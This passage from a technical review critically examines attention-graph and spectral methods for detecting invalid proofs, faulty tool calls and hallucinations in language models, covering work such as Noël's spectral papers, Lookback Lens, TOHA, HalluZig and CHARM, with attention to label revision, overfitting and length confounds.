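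Nested cross-validation makes the choices again for each test set, using only the other proofs. The held-out test uses one fixed fifth of the data (91 proofs), so each of its figures has a standard error of about four percentage points. When Noël instead tuned the threshold on the same proofs he scored, accuracy was between 85.9% and 95.6%.

These are very large effects for this field. A d of 3 corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.98 if both groups follow bell curves of equal width, whereas most of the detectors in the previous sections scored between 0.7 and 0.9. The effect on ordinary mathematical writing was much smaller. On 227 solutions to problems from the MATH benchmark, the best d for Llama-3.2-1B was 0.78, which corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.71. The threshold classified 77.1% of the solutions correctly, only one solution more than the 76.6% that always giving the more common answer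 would have scored. On a balanced subset of 106 solutions, accuracy was 68.4%, so there is probably a modest signal.

Noël attributes the drop to differences between errors in formal and informal mathematics. He suggests that formal errors are local and make the hidden states rough, while informal errors break the connection between parts of the argument. He points out that the best measure changed from HFER to the Fiedler value. His explanation is possible, but he searched every layer for the best of several measures, and with an effect this small, the best measure could easily change by chance. The drop may have a simpler cause in the design of the proof study.

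### Who wrote the proof

In the original data, every valid proof was written by a human and every invalid one by a model. A measure that detected only human style would therefore separate the two groups just as well as one that detected logic. Noël is aware of this and reports two controls.

Noël compared 16 model-written proofs that he judged logically sound, although Lean had rejected them, with 16 randomly chosen model-written proofs that had real errors. The Fiedler value at the final layer was higher for the sound proofs (d = 1.30, p = 0.002), but none of the other measures separated the groups. He calls the Fiedler result suggestive and attributes the lack of separation on the other measures to the small sample.

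Even "suggestive" may overstate the evidence. He found the 16 sound proofs, which he calls "reclaimed", by looking through rejected proofs that the spectral method had classed as valid. If a spectral measure helped select one group, it isn't surprising that a spectral measure can tell it from the other.

The second control is better because people wrote both the valid and the altered proofs, so authorship can't explain the differences between them. Noël altered 40 of the human-written proofs by deleting steps or substituting incorrect lemmas (earlier results that a proof relies on), and ran Llama-3.2-1B on them. At the last layer, HFER averaged 0.331 for the valid proofs and 0.378 for the altered ones, a d of about 1.1. The other measures also shifted, with effects of 0.9 to 1.2.

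This effect is still much smaller than the main result. The invalid proofs that models wrote had an average HFER of 0.450 at the same layer, so corrupting the logic moved the measure only about two-fifths of the way there. Authorship may account for the rest, or the models' errors may have been worse. Noël also compared the 40 altered proofs with all 154 valid ones rather than comparing each with its own original, which would have removed any differences between the problems.

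Deleting a step also shortens a proof, and length alone changes these measures. Bao, Qi and colleagues (2026) show this in *A Graph Signal Processing Perspective on Numerical Sequence Representations*, using an experiment with no right or wrong answers. They gave Llama-3.2-3B sequences of three-digit numbers, some constant, some repeating after 2 to 64 numbers and some chaotic, and measured the graph at lengths from 100 to 2,000 tokens. As the sequences grew longer, spectral entropy rose for every type. HFER fell, most steeply for the simplest sequences, but for the chaotic ones it fell only at first.

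A shorter text should therefore have a higher HFER and a lower spectral entropy. Noël found this change in the altered proofs, where entropy at the last layer fell from 3.01 to 2.79. However, the effect of length may not carry over from number sequences to proofs, and deleting a single step may shorten a proof too little to matter. Reporting the deletions and the substituted lemmas separately would help show whether length explains the change, because a substitution leaves the length almost unchanged.

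### Changing the labels

Noël did not keep Lean's verdicts as his labels, because Lean can reject a sound proof when it runs out of time or when the file doesn't import the right library. In his example, the theorem states that 2003 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 11, and the proof is a single command to simplify the arithmetic. The theorem is true and the command is a reasonable way to prove it, but Lean timed out. The spectral method had classed this proof as valid. Noël argues that the method detects "Platonic validity", the coherence of the reasoning, and that Lean's verdict is a flawed substitute for it.

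He therefore examined the proofs that Lean rejected and the method accepted, and relabeled 33 to 51 proofs per model. The headline effects and accuracies use the new labels.

Lean's verdicts do contain mistakes, so some correction was reasonable. But he looked for mistakes only where correcting them would help the method. Each changed label turns a false acceptance into a success. He did not look for sound proofs that both Lean and the method had rejected, which would have counted against the method.

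The number of proofs labeled valid also depends on the model. After the revision, it is 187 for Qwen2.5-7B, 193 for Llama-3.1-8B and 205 for Phi-3.5-mini, although all three processed the same 454 texts. A proof's coherence can't depend on which model processes it, so at least some of these labels record the method's own output.

Noël's reply is an audit. Two raters independently sorted 51 of the relabelled proofs by the reason for their failure, with a Cohen's κ of 0.82. (κ measures agreement beyond what chance would produce, and 1 is perfect.) They found:

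| Reason Lean rejected the proof | Share |
|---|---|
| Semantically valid, with minor structural issues | 37.3% |
| Environment or missing imports | 27.5% |
| Timeout or computational limit | 13.7% |
| Incomplete, with the model admitting failure | 13.7% |
| Syntax or version issues | 7.8% |

He adds the first two rows and concludes that 64.8% failed on technical grounds only. The high κ shows that the raters applied the categories consistently, but it doesn't answer the objection, because the audit covered only proofs that the method had already picked out. The results also undermine some of the new labels. Seven of the 51 proofs are described as incomplete in the models' own output, so they aren't valid in any sense. A missing import stops Lean before it checks the proof, so it doesn't show that the proof is sound either. Raters who don't know the spectral scores could fix this by judging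 all 300 rejected proofs, which would give one set of labels for every model.

The revision may also explain an oddity in the accuracy figures. With a d of 3, the best threshold should classify about 93% of proofs correctly, and a threshold chosen on several hundred proofs should do almost as well on new ones. For Llama-3.1-8B, however, accuracy falls from 94.1% with a tuned threshold to 85.9% in cross-validation. Noël attributes the gap to calibration rather than overfitting, since the classifier has only one parameter. But the measure and layer were also chosen, and calibrating one threshold seems unlikely to account for eight points.

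The 39 proofs relabelled for that model make up 8.6% of the total. If they counted as errors again, the tuned accuracy would be 85.5%, almost exactly the cross-validated figure. For Llama-3.2-1B the same subtraction gives 84.4%, against 83.9% in cross-validation. The match is looser for other models, and for Mistral-7B it is poor (78.0% against 83.9%). Still, most of the paper's other results are described as using corrected labels and the cross-validation isn't, so it may well have used Lean's original verdicts. If so, it is the most trustworthy result in the paper, but its baseline is higher than it appears, because always answering "invalid" is right 66% of the time with the original labels, compared with 57% after the revision.

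### Sliding windows and induction heads

Noël makes two claims about where the signal comes from, and neither has much support.

Of the seven models, Noël lists only Mistral-7B as using sliding window attention, in which a token can attend only to a fixed number of the most recent tokens. Smoothness was the best measure for Mistral-7B, and Noël concludes that the window moves the signal from HFER to smoothness. But the window is 4,096 tokens long, and Noël gives the typical length of a proof as under 1,000. In a text that fits inside the window, every token can still attend to everything before it, so the attention matrix has the same form as it would without the window. Smoothness was also the best measure for Phi-3.5-mini, which has no window according to the paper, and cross-validation picked HFER for Mistral-7B. Either some other difference between the models determines which measure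 is best, or both measures work and the choice between them is partly luck.

The second is the abstract's claim that "causal ablation" traces the signal to induction heads. An induction head looks for an earlier occurrence of the current token and helps the model repeat whatever came next. To test the claim, one would disable these heads, separately disable an equal number of randomly chosen heads, and see whether disabling the induction heads shrinks the gap between valid and invalid proofs more. The paper contains no such experiment, so the claim is unsupported. Its ablation section varies the threshold, the Laplacian and the averaging of heads, and its list of limitations describes the method as "diagnostic, not causal" and leaves the mechanism to future work.

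### Short false statements

The earlier framework paper tested the same measures on false statements that Noël wrote himself, such as "Two plus two equals seven" and "Shakespeare was born after he died". The models were GPT-2, the smaller DistilGPT-2 and the larger GPT-2 Medium.

Final-layer HFER was higher for contradictions of this kind than for true statements (for example, 0.22 against 0.14 in GPT-2). The effect sizes were between 1.05 and 1.20, which the paper calls significant. However, the figures plot three runs per model. If each group had only three members, an effect would need to be about twice as large to pass the usual significance test. Statements with one name swapped for another had slightly higher entropy than true ones (0.74 against 0.71 in GPT-2) and a similar Fiedler value. For a third kind of error, which the paper calls semantic, HFER and entropy were mostly within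 the range of true statements. The only consistent difference was a slightly higher Fiedler value at the final layer (0.81 against 0.77 in GPT-2).

Noël built a detector that flags a statement if its final-layer Fiedler value is far enough above the average for true statements. It classified 88.75% of 80 statements correctly, compared with 75% for a detector based on perplexity. Fifty of the statements were true, so always answering "true" would have scored 62.5%. Noël optimised a separate threshold for each subject area and doesn't mention setting aside any statements for this, so the 88.75% figure is probably too high.

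The detector flags high Fiedler values, so it would also fail on newer models, according to the paper's results. False statements lowered the Fiedler value slightly in Phi-3-mini and Llama-3.2-1B, and from 0.80 to 0.20 in Qwen2.5-7B.

### Faulty tool calls

An agent is a language model that acts through other software, for instance by calling a function that books an appointment. A correctly formatted call can still contain a wrong value or name a function that doesn't exist. Noël (2026), in *Spectral Guardrails for Agents in the Wild*, tried to catch such calls before they run. Three models each produced 1,000 calls, of which 20 to 22% were faulty. The models made these errors themselves, unlike the errors in the proofs, so the study is closer to how people would use a detector.

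In the paper's most prominent result, smoothness at layer 26 of Llama-3.1-8B detected 213 of 217 faulty calls (98.2%). Noël calls this near-perfect detection and describes hallucination as a "thermodynamic state change" in which attention turns into noise.

The paper doesn't give the false alarm rate, but it does give the precision, the share of flagged calls that really were faulty. This was 23.6%. If 213 correct alarms make up 23.6% of all alarms, there were about 900 alarms, of which about 690 were false. Only 783 calls were valid, so the detector flagged 88% of them. The same arithmetic works for the paper's other detectors:

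| Model and type of call | Measures used | Faulty calls caught | Precision | Share of calls that were faulty | Valid calls flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, general | Smoothness, layer 26 | 98.2% | 23.6% | 21.7% | 88% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, general | Five combined | 97.7% | 34.0% | 21.7% | 53% |
| Mistral-7B, general | Spectral entropy, layer 3 | 94.7% | 22.0% | 20.7% | 88% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, general | Smoothness, layer 7 | 78.0% | 40.0% | 20.0% | 29% |
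| Llama-3.1-8B, finance | Spectral entropy, layer 27 | 95.8% | 64.4% | 61.3% | 84% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, finance | Three combined | 86.1% | 81.0% | 61.3% | 32% |

A detector that flagged every call would catch 100% of the faulty ones with a precision of 21.7%. The layer-26 detector is barely better, with a reported AUROC of 0.541. Perplexity flagged nearly every call by Qwen2.5-0.5B, and Noël calls its high catch rate illusory because its precision matched the share of faulty calls. By that standard, the layer-26 detector's 98.2% catch rate is also illusory, so it can't support what Noël calls the "Loud Liar" phenomenon, the idea that Llama's errors are unusually conspicuous.

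At its best layer, smoothness alone reached an AUROC of 0.76 for Llama-3.1-8B, 0.80 for Mistral-7B and 0.81 for Qwen2.5-0.5B, which is a real signal. Combinations of five measures reached 0.85, 0.90 and 0.88, but a model with 32 layers and four measures per layer has over 260 million possible sets of five, so some could score well by chance. Noël says he set the thresholds on 50 to 100 separate examples, but the reported counts cover all the faulty calls, so he doesn't seem to have excluded those examples from the results. The paper also doesn't describe a separate set for choosing the measures. The single-measure figures are more reliable, although they too come from the best of many layers.

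### Which direction indicates an error

If invalid reasoning had a characteristic shape, as Noël proposes, the measures should move in the same direction from one study to the next. They don't. The table shows how errors compared with correct or supported text in his four papers:

| Material | HFER | Spectral entropy | Fiedler value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal proofs | Higher | Mostly lower | Lower |
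| Short false statements, GPT-2 models | Higher or unchanged | Higher or unchanged | Higher or unchanged |
| Short false statements, newer models | No clear change | Higher | Lower |
| Statements that contradict a given context | Lower | Higher in Llama, lower in Qwen | Slightly lower |
| Tool calls | Not stated | Higher | Lower |

The clearest conflict is over spectral entropy. In the proof study, Noël lists higher entropy as a mark of valid reasoning and explains that valid proofs use a greater variety of links between tokens. In the tool-use study, he uses the same formula but presents higher entropy as the mark of hallucination and explains it as disorder. He gives a reasonable-sounding explanation for each of these opposite results, which is a reason not to put much trust in either explanation.

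Whether a high or a low HFER signals an error also varies. In *Catching Contamination Before Generation*, Noël gave Llama-3.2-1B short stories such as "Yara lives in Dalmora. Dalmora is on the coast", followed by a statement that either agreed with the story or contradicted it. Averaged over layers 2 to 5, HFER was about 0.52 for statements that agreed and 0.05 for those that contradicted it, so here a low value indicated a contradiction. Without the story, the AUROC was 0.50.

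These last results are hard to accept. With a standard deviation of 0.01, the gap between 0.52 and 0.05 gives an effect size (d) of 47, far larger than a small model's understanding of a story is likely to produce. A difference in how the two sets of prompts were constructed could produce a gap this large. The paper also reports an average difference of −0.035 for the same model and layers, less than a tenth the size of that gap, and does not explain the discrepancy.

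The direction can even change between layers of a single model. *Geometry of Reason* states that the effects have a consistent direction in all architectures, but its detailed results contradict this. In Llama-3.2-3B, valid proofs had lower spectral entropy than invalid ones at layer 25 (1.82 against 2.45) and higher spectral entropy at layer 27 (3.03 against 2.44). Both effects are very large (d = −2.84 and +2.56). In Llama-3.2-1B, valid proofs were smoother at layer 0 and less smooth at layers 6 to 8. In a version of Qwen that passes each token through only some of its subnetworks, valid proofs had lower entropy at layer 14. A detector could handle these differences by learning the direction for each layer from labelled examples, but the explanation in terms of orderly and disorderly reasoning would not hold.

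The results on number sequences suggest a more ordinary explanation. Bao and colleagues found that complex sequences had a higher HFER, a higher spectral entropy and a weaker connection between parts of the graph than simple ones of the same length. In a preliminary comparison, prose and computer code differed from number sequences in the same directions. So the measures vary with a text's complexity, type and length even when no errors are involved. If wrong answers are longer or more repetitive than right ones in one dataset but shorter or less repetitive in another, the direction of the difference will change too.

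For the proofs, length is a more likely influence than complexity. Greater complexity raised both HFER and spectral entropy, whereas greater length mostly lowered HFER and raised entropy. At layer 30 of Llama-3.1-8B, the two measures had a correlation of −0.975 across Noël's proofs, which matches the pattern for length. The comparison is rough because Bao and colleagues averaged over layers and excluded the start-of-text token, which is usually the main sink.

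## Links between the context and the answer

The statistics in the previous sections treat all tokens alike. When the prompt contains a passage that the answer should be based on, a detector can divide the tokens into prompt and answer and measure the attention between the two groups. Such detectors look for one kind of hallucination, a claim that the passage does not support.

In the small matrix below, tokens 1 and 2 are the prompt and tokens 3 and 4 are the answer so far:

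$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 0.6 & 0.4 & 0 & 0 \\ 0.5 & 0.2 & 0.3 & 0 \\ 0.1 & 0.3 & 0.4 & 0.2 \end{pmatrix}$$

### The lookback ratio

Chuang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Lookback Lens*, introduced the simplest of these statistics. Each time the model writes a token, they take the average weight that a head gives to a context token and the average weight it gives to a newly written token, and compute

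$$\text{lookback ratio} = \frac{\bar a_{\text{context}}}{\bar a_{\text{context}} + \bar a_{\text{new}}}$$

The model generates its fifth token using row 4. The average weight is (0.1 + 0.3)/2 = 0.2 on the context and (0.4 + 0.2)/2 = 0.3 on the new text, so the ratio is 0.2/(0.2 + 0.3) = 0.4. A low ratio means the head attends mainly to the model's own words.

The ratio compares average attention per token, so it usually differs from the share of attention that goes to the context. Suppose a head always divides its attention equally between a context of 1,000 tokens and the answer. The ratio is 0.01 when the answer has 10 tokens and 0.09 when it has 100. The ratio can therefore rise as an answer gets longer, even if the share of attention on the context doesn't change.

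Chuang and colleagues judge a stretch of text by averaging each head's ratio over the text's tokens and giving the averages to a logistic regression, which has 1,024 inputs for Llama-2-7B, one per head. *AggTruth* (2025) uses related features, computed only from new tokens' attention to the passage.

Chuang and colleagues had Llama-2-7B-Chat summarize 1,000 news articles from the CNN/DM dataset and answer 2,655 questions from Natural Questions (NQ) with documents in the prompt. GPT-4o marked the unsupported parts of each response, and human raters agreed with it on 97% of a sample of 70 summaries. On spans marked in advance, the lookback probe reached an AUROC of 0.912 for question answering and 0.888 for summaries. A probe on the hidden states of layer 28 reached 0.914 and 0.833.

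In real use nobody marks the spans in advance, so the probes were also tested on every chunk of eight tokens. The lookback probe scored 0.871 and 0.853 on the task it was trained on, but only 0.66 when trained on one task and tested on the other. The hidden-state probe's score dropped more, from above 0.95 to below 0.60.

The scores within a task may be too high. In *Neural Message-Passing on Attention Graphs for Hallucination Detection*, Frasca, Bar-Shalom and colleagues (2025) reused the same responses and labels, but with no text shared between the training and test sets. The lookback probe then scored 0.719 on NQ and 0.744 on CNN/DM, and the best hidden-state probe scored 0.730 and 0.713. These scores are for single tokens, which are harder to classify than chunks, but the hidden-state probe's fall of over 20 points suggests it had partly memorised texts that appeared on both sides of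 the original split.

Chuang and colleagues also transferred their detector to Llama-2-13B-Chat, which has 1,600 heads. They fitted a linear regression that predicts the smaller model's ratios from the larger one's, then applied the existing probe. On marked spans in question answering, the transferred probe scored 0.806, compared with 0.933 for a probe trained on the larger model.

The attention can come from a model other than the one that wrote the answer. *FlashAttention with Statistics* (2026) uses a small proxy model to read the context and the finished answer. Standard methods of extracting attention features store the whole attention matrix, a practical obstacle that the paper also addresses. Some statistics can be computed exactly during the ordinary attention calculation, while others need a second pass over the scores. Adding attention features significantly improved F1, a measure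 that combines precision with the share of errors caught, in 6 of 12 combinations of dataset and proxy model, and never significantly lowered it.

### The cost of attaching the answer to the prompt

Bazarova, Volodichev and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Detection in LLMs with Topological Divergence on Attention Graphs*, measure how easily the answer's tokens connect to the prompt. For each head, their method, TOHA, has four steps:

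1. Turn each weight into a distance, 1 − A_ij, and ignore its direction. Strongly linked tokens are then close together.
2. Set all distances between prompt tokens to zero, so that the prompt acts as a single node.
3. Find the set of links with the smallest total length that connects every answer token to the prompt, either directly or through other answer tokens. This is a minimum spanning forest.
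4. Add up the lengths of these links and divide by the number of answer tokens.

In the example, token 3 is at distances 0.5 and 0.8 from the two prompt tokens. Token 4 is at distances 0.9 and 0.7 from them, and 0.6 from token 3. The solution with the smallest total distance attaches token 3 to token 1 (0.5) and token 4 to token 3 (0.6). The total is 1.1, or 0.55 per answer token. A high value should indicate an unsupported answer.

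Topology, the study of properties such as connectedness and holes, offers another way to compute the same number. The calculation starts with only the links of length zero and gradually allows longer ones. Token 3 joins the prompt when the limit reaches 0.5, and token 4 joins at 0.6. The lengths at which separate pieces merge form a "barcode", and their sum is again 1.1. Bazarova and colleagues call this sum the topological divergence between answer and prompt.

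For a causal model, the divergence is close to a simpler quantity, the sum over answer tokens of 1 minus the token's largest attention weight on an earlier token. The divergence can't exceed this sum, because linking each answer token to the earlier token it attends to most always connects the whole answer to the prompt. The two are equal in the example, and they differ only if some token provides the strongest links between two or more otherwise separate groups of tokens. So the divergence mostly measures how strongly each answer token concentrates on one earlier token, which may itself belong to the answer.

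As a result, TOHA and the lookback ratio can disagree. Suppose token 4 attends mainly to the answer, with a row of (0.05, 0.05, 0.8, 0.1). The lookback ratio falls from 0.40 to 0.10, which suggests a weaker connection between the answer and the context. The divergence also falls, from 1.1 to 0.7, because token 4 now attaches to token 3 at a distance of only 0.2, but a lower divergence suggests a closer connection. Bazarova and colleagues describe a divergence of zero as the ideal case in which every answer token attends fully to some prompt token. The divergence would also be zero if only the first answer token attended fully to a prompt token and each later token attended fully to the one before it.

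### Choosing the heads

TOHA uses labelled answers to choose attention heads, though it doesn't train a classifier. Bazarova and colleagues take 100 labelled answers and rank the heads by how much higher their average divergence is for hallucinated answers than for supported ones. They then average the divergence over the top heads, choosing the number of heads (at most 10) that gives the best AUROC on the same 100 answers. Performance stayed mostly stable when they used only 50 labelled answers.

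The same four heads in Mistral-7B, and the same three in Llama-2-7B, separated the two kinds of answer well on each of three datasets. Many of the selected heads were also among the model's 25 strongest copying heads (also called induction heads). Since researchers can identify copying heads without hallucination labels, Bazarova and colleagues tried averaging the four strongest. For Llama-2-7B this worked nearly as well as the full method, with an AUROC of 0.89 instead of 0.90 on the conversational questions of CoQA, but for Mistral-7B it lowered the AUROC from 0.89 to 0.77.

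When there is nothing to copy, copying heads tend to attend to the first token. Bazarova and colleagues saw this more often in hallucinated answers. This is hard to reconcile with their formula, because a weight of 0.9 on the first token creates a link of length 0.1, which makes the answer look closely connected to the prompt. The divergence can be higher for hallucinations only if the heads put less weight on the first token than they put on tokens they copy, for instance 0.6 instead of 0.9.

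A correct answer in the model's own words would also give copying heads little to copy, so TOHA could raise false alarms on good paraphrases. Its main tests are unlikely to reveal this, because of how Bazarova and colleagues chose the answers.

### How well TOHA works

They tested five models on five datasets. The table gives TOHA's AUROC followed by that of SelfCheckGPT, which generates 20 further answers to the same prompt and checks the original against them:

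| Model | MS MARCO | CNN/DM | CoQA | SQuAD | XSum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.76 / 0.67 | 0.60 / 0.59 | 0.89 / 0.93 | 0.96 / 0.83 | 0.66 / 0.71 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.65 / 0.60 | 0.56 / 0.60 | 0.90 / 0.77 | 0.87 / 0.78 | 0.68 / 0.67 |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.67 / 0.61 | 0.56 / 0.60 | 0.92 / 0.88 | 0.88 / 0.75 | 0.66 / 0.61 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | – | – | 0.84 / 0.95 | 0.87 / 0.78 | 0.65 / 0.75 |
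| Qwen2.5-7B | – | – | 0.79 / 0.75 | 0.77 / 0.77 | 0.69 / 0.72 |

TOHA is ahead in 13 of the 21 cases and ties in one, using a small fraction of the computation. In the main comparison, where SelfCheckGPT used only one additional answer, TOHA had the best average rank of nine methods, including perplexity, token entropy and LLM-Check.

Its scores vary far more between datasets than between models. They are high on CoQA and SQuAD and modest on the other three, and the labelling rules may partly explain this. The labels for MS MARCO and CNN/DM come from the human annotators of RAGTruth. On CoQA and SQuAD, Bazarova and colleagues counted an answer as supported only if it matched the reference exactly, and as a hallucination only if it had little overlap with the reference and GPT-4o confirmed the error. Answers in between, such as a correct paraphrase or a full sentence containing the reference,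 fell into neither group. The remaining verbatim copies and clear mismatches are easy to tell apart for a method that relies on copying heads.

The SQuAD prompt also asked for a complete sentence, while the references are short phrases. An answer that matches exactly is therefore unusually short, and the 0.96 for Mistral-7B may partly reflect answer length. The other three datasets better indicate how TOHA would perform in use. But their answers are longer, and Bazarova and colleagues note that a few unsupported words in a long answer have little effect on its average.

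The TOHA study also compared the divergence with the lookback ratio, using the same head selection for both. The divergence scored much higher, for example 0.90 against 0.76 on CoQA with Llama-2-7B. That advantage disappeared in the SinkProbe study, where Binkowski and colleagues trained a probe on each set of features. On Mistral-Nemo, the lookback features were slightly better on average. TOHA's strength therefore seems to be that it works with few labels, and there is little evidence that the divergence contains information the simpler ratio lacks.

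### Earlier topological features, and loops across layers

Before anyone applied topological features of attention to hallucination, Kushnareva and colleagues (2021) used them to tell machine-written text from human text, and Kostenok, Cherniavskii and Zaytsev (2023) used them to estimate the uncertainty of a transformer's predictions. Bazarova and colleagues tested features of this kind, such as total barcode length and average degree, on the whole attention graph. Classifiers trained on these features scored between 0.67 and 0.70, while classifiers trained on the divergence between answer and prompt scored between 0.75 and 0.98. When TOHA used the minimum spanning tree of the whole graph, its AUROC on CoQA fell from about 0.90 to 0.75 for one model and 0.60 for another. Separating the prompt from the answer therefore appears to matter more than the topology.

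*HalluZig* (Samaga, Gonzalez Arroyo and Dey, 2026) returns to the undivided graph but follows it from layer to layer. The method averages the heads of each layer and keeps the strongest 10% of links. Between each pair of neighbouring layers, it inserts a graph containing the links of both. Going from a layer to the combined graph only adds links, and going from there to the next layer only removes them. This alternating sequence, called a zigzag filtration, makes it possible to track when features of the graph appear and disappear.

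Samaga and colleagues track loops. If layers 1 to 6 all link tokens 1, 2 and 3 in a triangle and layer 7 loses one side, the loop lasts from layer 1 until the last combined graph before layer 7. They turn the list of lifetimes into a 32-by-32 image and classify it with a random forest, a combination of many decision trees. They expect facts to produce stable loops and hallucinations to produce many short-lived ones. However, their main experiments discard every loop that lasts fewer than five layers, which removes the feature that is supposed to indicate hallucination.

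Their headline scores come from the best of several random seeds. For Llama-2-7B on passages that human annotators checked for errors, this was 0.82, while the average over five seeds was 0.79. LLM-Check's attention score reached 0.72 on the same data. On the NQ-Open questions, HalluZig's best run beat LapEigvals only with Llama-3.2-3B, and its average was lower than LapEigvals with both models:

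| | HalluZig, best run | HalluZig, average | LapEigvals |
|---|---|---|---|
| NQ-Open, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.730 | 0.683 | 0.748 |
| NQ-Open, Llama-3.2-3B | 0.712 | 0.673 | 0.693 |
| TruthfulQA, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.733 | 0.659 | 0.589 |
| TruthfulQA, Llama-3.2-3B | 0.641 | 0.621 | 0.539 |

The TruthfulQA comparison is also uncertain. GPT-4o-mini put 711 of the 817 answers in one category, so a test set contains fewer than 20 answers from the rarer category and the standard error is at least 0.06.

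Text length is a bigger concern. The number of independent loops in a graph is the number of links minus the number of nodes, plus the number of separate parts. A text of 100 tokens has 4,950 possible links, of which HalluZig would keep 495, so the graph has at least 396 loops. For a text of 200 tokens, the minimum is 1,791. An image built from these loops therefore encodes the text's length, regardless of its content.

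Summary length could explain HalluZig's result on RAGTruth's summaries, where it reached 0.73 for Llama-2-7B, compared with 0.54 for LLM-Check. A summary counts as hallucinated if any part of it is unsupported, and long summaries have more parts that could be unsupported. A probe given only the token count would show how much of the 0.73 comes from length.

### Learning from the graph

The methods described so far use a statistic chosen in advance. Frasca and colleagues instead train a neural network on the attention graph itself. In their detector, CHARM, each token is a node labeled with its attention to itself in every head. Each link between tokens is labeled with its attention weight in every head and with whether it leads back to the prompt or to the answer.

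The network then passes messages along the links. For each link from a token to an earlier one, a small network computes a message from the features of both tokens and the link. Another small network combines the sum of the messages a token receives with the token's existing features. After several rounds, a token's features also depend on tokens it is linked to only indirectly. A final layer scores single tokens or, after averaging, the entire answer.

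Frasca and colleagues prove that one round is enough to approximate the lookback ratio as closely as desired. In the example, token 4 could add up its weights on prompt tokens (0.1 + 0.3) separately from its weight on the earlier answer token (0.4), then divide. The proof applies when the graph keeps every link, but in the experiments CHARM ignores weights of 0.05 or less. If a head spreads its attention evenly over a passage of 1,000 tokens, each token gets at most 0.001, so CHARM drops all of the head's links to the passage. The trained detector therefore can't always reproduce the ratio.

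The table gives AUROCs for single tokens of Llama-2-7B-Chat's responses (NQ and CNN/DM) and for whole answers by Mistral-7B (the other three sets):

| | NQ | CNN/DM | Movies | WinoBias | Math |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookback Lens | 0.719 | 0.744 | – | – | – |
| LapEigvals | – | – | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.736 |
| Hidden states, layer 24 | 0.730 | 0.713 | 0.770 | 0.766 | 0.777 |
| CHARM, attention only | 0.748 | 0.754 | 0.803 | 0.704 | 0.765 |
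| CHARM, attention and hidden states | 0.722 | 0.709 | 0.797 | 0.778 | 0.808 |

CHARM outscores the lookback probe by only 0.029 on NQ and 0.010 on CNN/DM, though it is a much more flexible model. Its lead also doesn't transfer reliably between datasets. When both were trained on NQ and tested on CNN/DM, CHARM scored 0.641 and the lookback probe 0.686. With the datasets swapped, CHARM scored higher, 0.655 to 0.620.

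Frasca and colleagues also trained a similar network on the nodes alone, without the links. This lowered the best result on CNN/DM from 0.754 to 0.708, but on the mathematics problems only from 0.817 to 0.806. So the links between tokens help when the answer has to follow a passage but make little difference otherwise. The strongest links seem to provide most of the useful information. On NQ, ignoring links with weights of up to 0.5 removed over 99% of the possible links but lowered the area under the precision–recall curve only from 0.403 to 0.384.

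### Rapid changes in attention

*Detecting Contextual Hallucinations in Large Language Models with Frequency-Aware Attention* (ICML 2026) treats an attention distribution as a signal, like a sound recording, and measures how much it fluctuates during generation. Suppose a head gives the four tokens of a passage weights of (0.4, 0.4, 0.1, 0.1). Reordering the weights to (0.4, 0.1, 0.4, 0.1) makes the signal more jagged but leaves the lookback ratio and the attention entropy unchanged. The Fourier transform, which splits a signal into slow and fast oscillations, detects the difference. For four values, the fastest component is the first minus the second plus the third minus the fourth, which is 0 for the smooth signal and 0.6 for the jagged one.

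"Frequency" means something different here than in the high-frequency energy ratio (HFER). HFER measures how much hidden states differ between tokens that attention links strongly, wherever they appear in the text, so renumbering the tokens of a graph leaves it unchanged. The Fourier transform compares neighboring values in a sequence, and reordering them can turn a smooth signal into a jagged one, as in the example.

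The paper reports that hallucinated tokens have more high-frequency attention energy, and interprets this as fragmented and unstable grounding. On two benchmarks, RAGTruth and HalluRAG, a small detector based on this energy outperformed methods that use hidden states, other attention features or a separate check of the text.

The interpretation can't hold for every head. A copying head that puts all its weight on the one relevant word produces the signal (1, 0, 0, 0). Its fastest component is 1, which is higher than in the jagged example. Sharp focus on the right word and scattered attention both produce high frequencies, so a detector has to learn from labelled data which heads' fluctuations indicate an error.

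### Attending to the wrong part of the context

A model can attend closely to a passage and still misreport it. Suppose a passage says that a bridge opened in 1932 and closed in 1987, and a model asked for the opening date attends to "1987" and copies it. The lookback ratio averages attention over all context tokens, and TOHA merges those tokens into one node, so neither depends on which part of the context receives the attention. Both statistics stay the same if row 3 of the example changes from (0.5, 0.2, 0.3) to (0.2, 0.5, 0.3). If token 1 is the right date and token 2 the wrong one, neither method can detect the mistake from that row.

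An attention sink in the prompt causes a similar problem, because the weight on the sink counts as attention to the context. Binkowski and colleagues argue that sinks among the answer's tokens make the model refer to its own words and are closely associated with hallucination. They also argue that sinks in the prompt don't reliably lower the risk of hallucination.

Chuang and colleagues used the lookback probe to try to prevent hallucinations when Llama-2-7B-Chat summarized XSum articles. They repeatedly sampled eight possible continuations of eight tokens each and kept the one that the probe rated as best supported. The number of summaries with hallucinations fell from 510 to 414 out of 1,000, which suggests that the probe measures something relevant to grounding. But a good lookback score does not guarantee that the text is supported, since two-fifths of the summaries still contained an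 unsupported claim even though the probe had been used to select every chunk.

Models that answer questions about images can also attend strongly to the evidence while favouring the wrong answer. *When Looking Is Not Enough* (2026) examined cases in which such a model answered wrongly, and read off the answer that each layer favoured. The layer with the most attention on the image favoured the correct answer in only 7.7% of cases. The layer where that attention varied least across image patches favoured it in 43%. Low accuracy is to be expected because the sample contains only errors, and 43% would be no better than guessing if every question had a yes-or-no answer.

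CHARM's results on WinoBias support the same conclusion for text. WinoBias tests whether gender stereotypes affect which person a model takes a pronoun to mean. CHARM scored 0.704 with attention alone, below the hidden-state probe's 0.766, and 0.778 with hidden states added. The hidden states therefore contain information about these errors that CHARM did not find in the attention weights.

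## Checking whether the statistic only measures length

Most statistics of an attention matrix change with the number of tokens, because later tokens have more earlier tokens to attend to. On many benchmarks, wrong answers differ in length from right ones. A detector can therefore reach a high AUROC even if the attention weights contain no information about whether an answer is true.

### How length changes the statistics

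The effect is easiest to calculate for a head that spreads its attention evenly over the current token and all earlier ones. Row i then has i weights of 1/i, so its entropy is ln i, and the mean entropy over a text of n tokens is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln i = \frac{\ln(n!)}{n}$$

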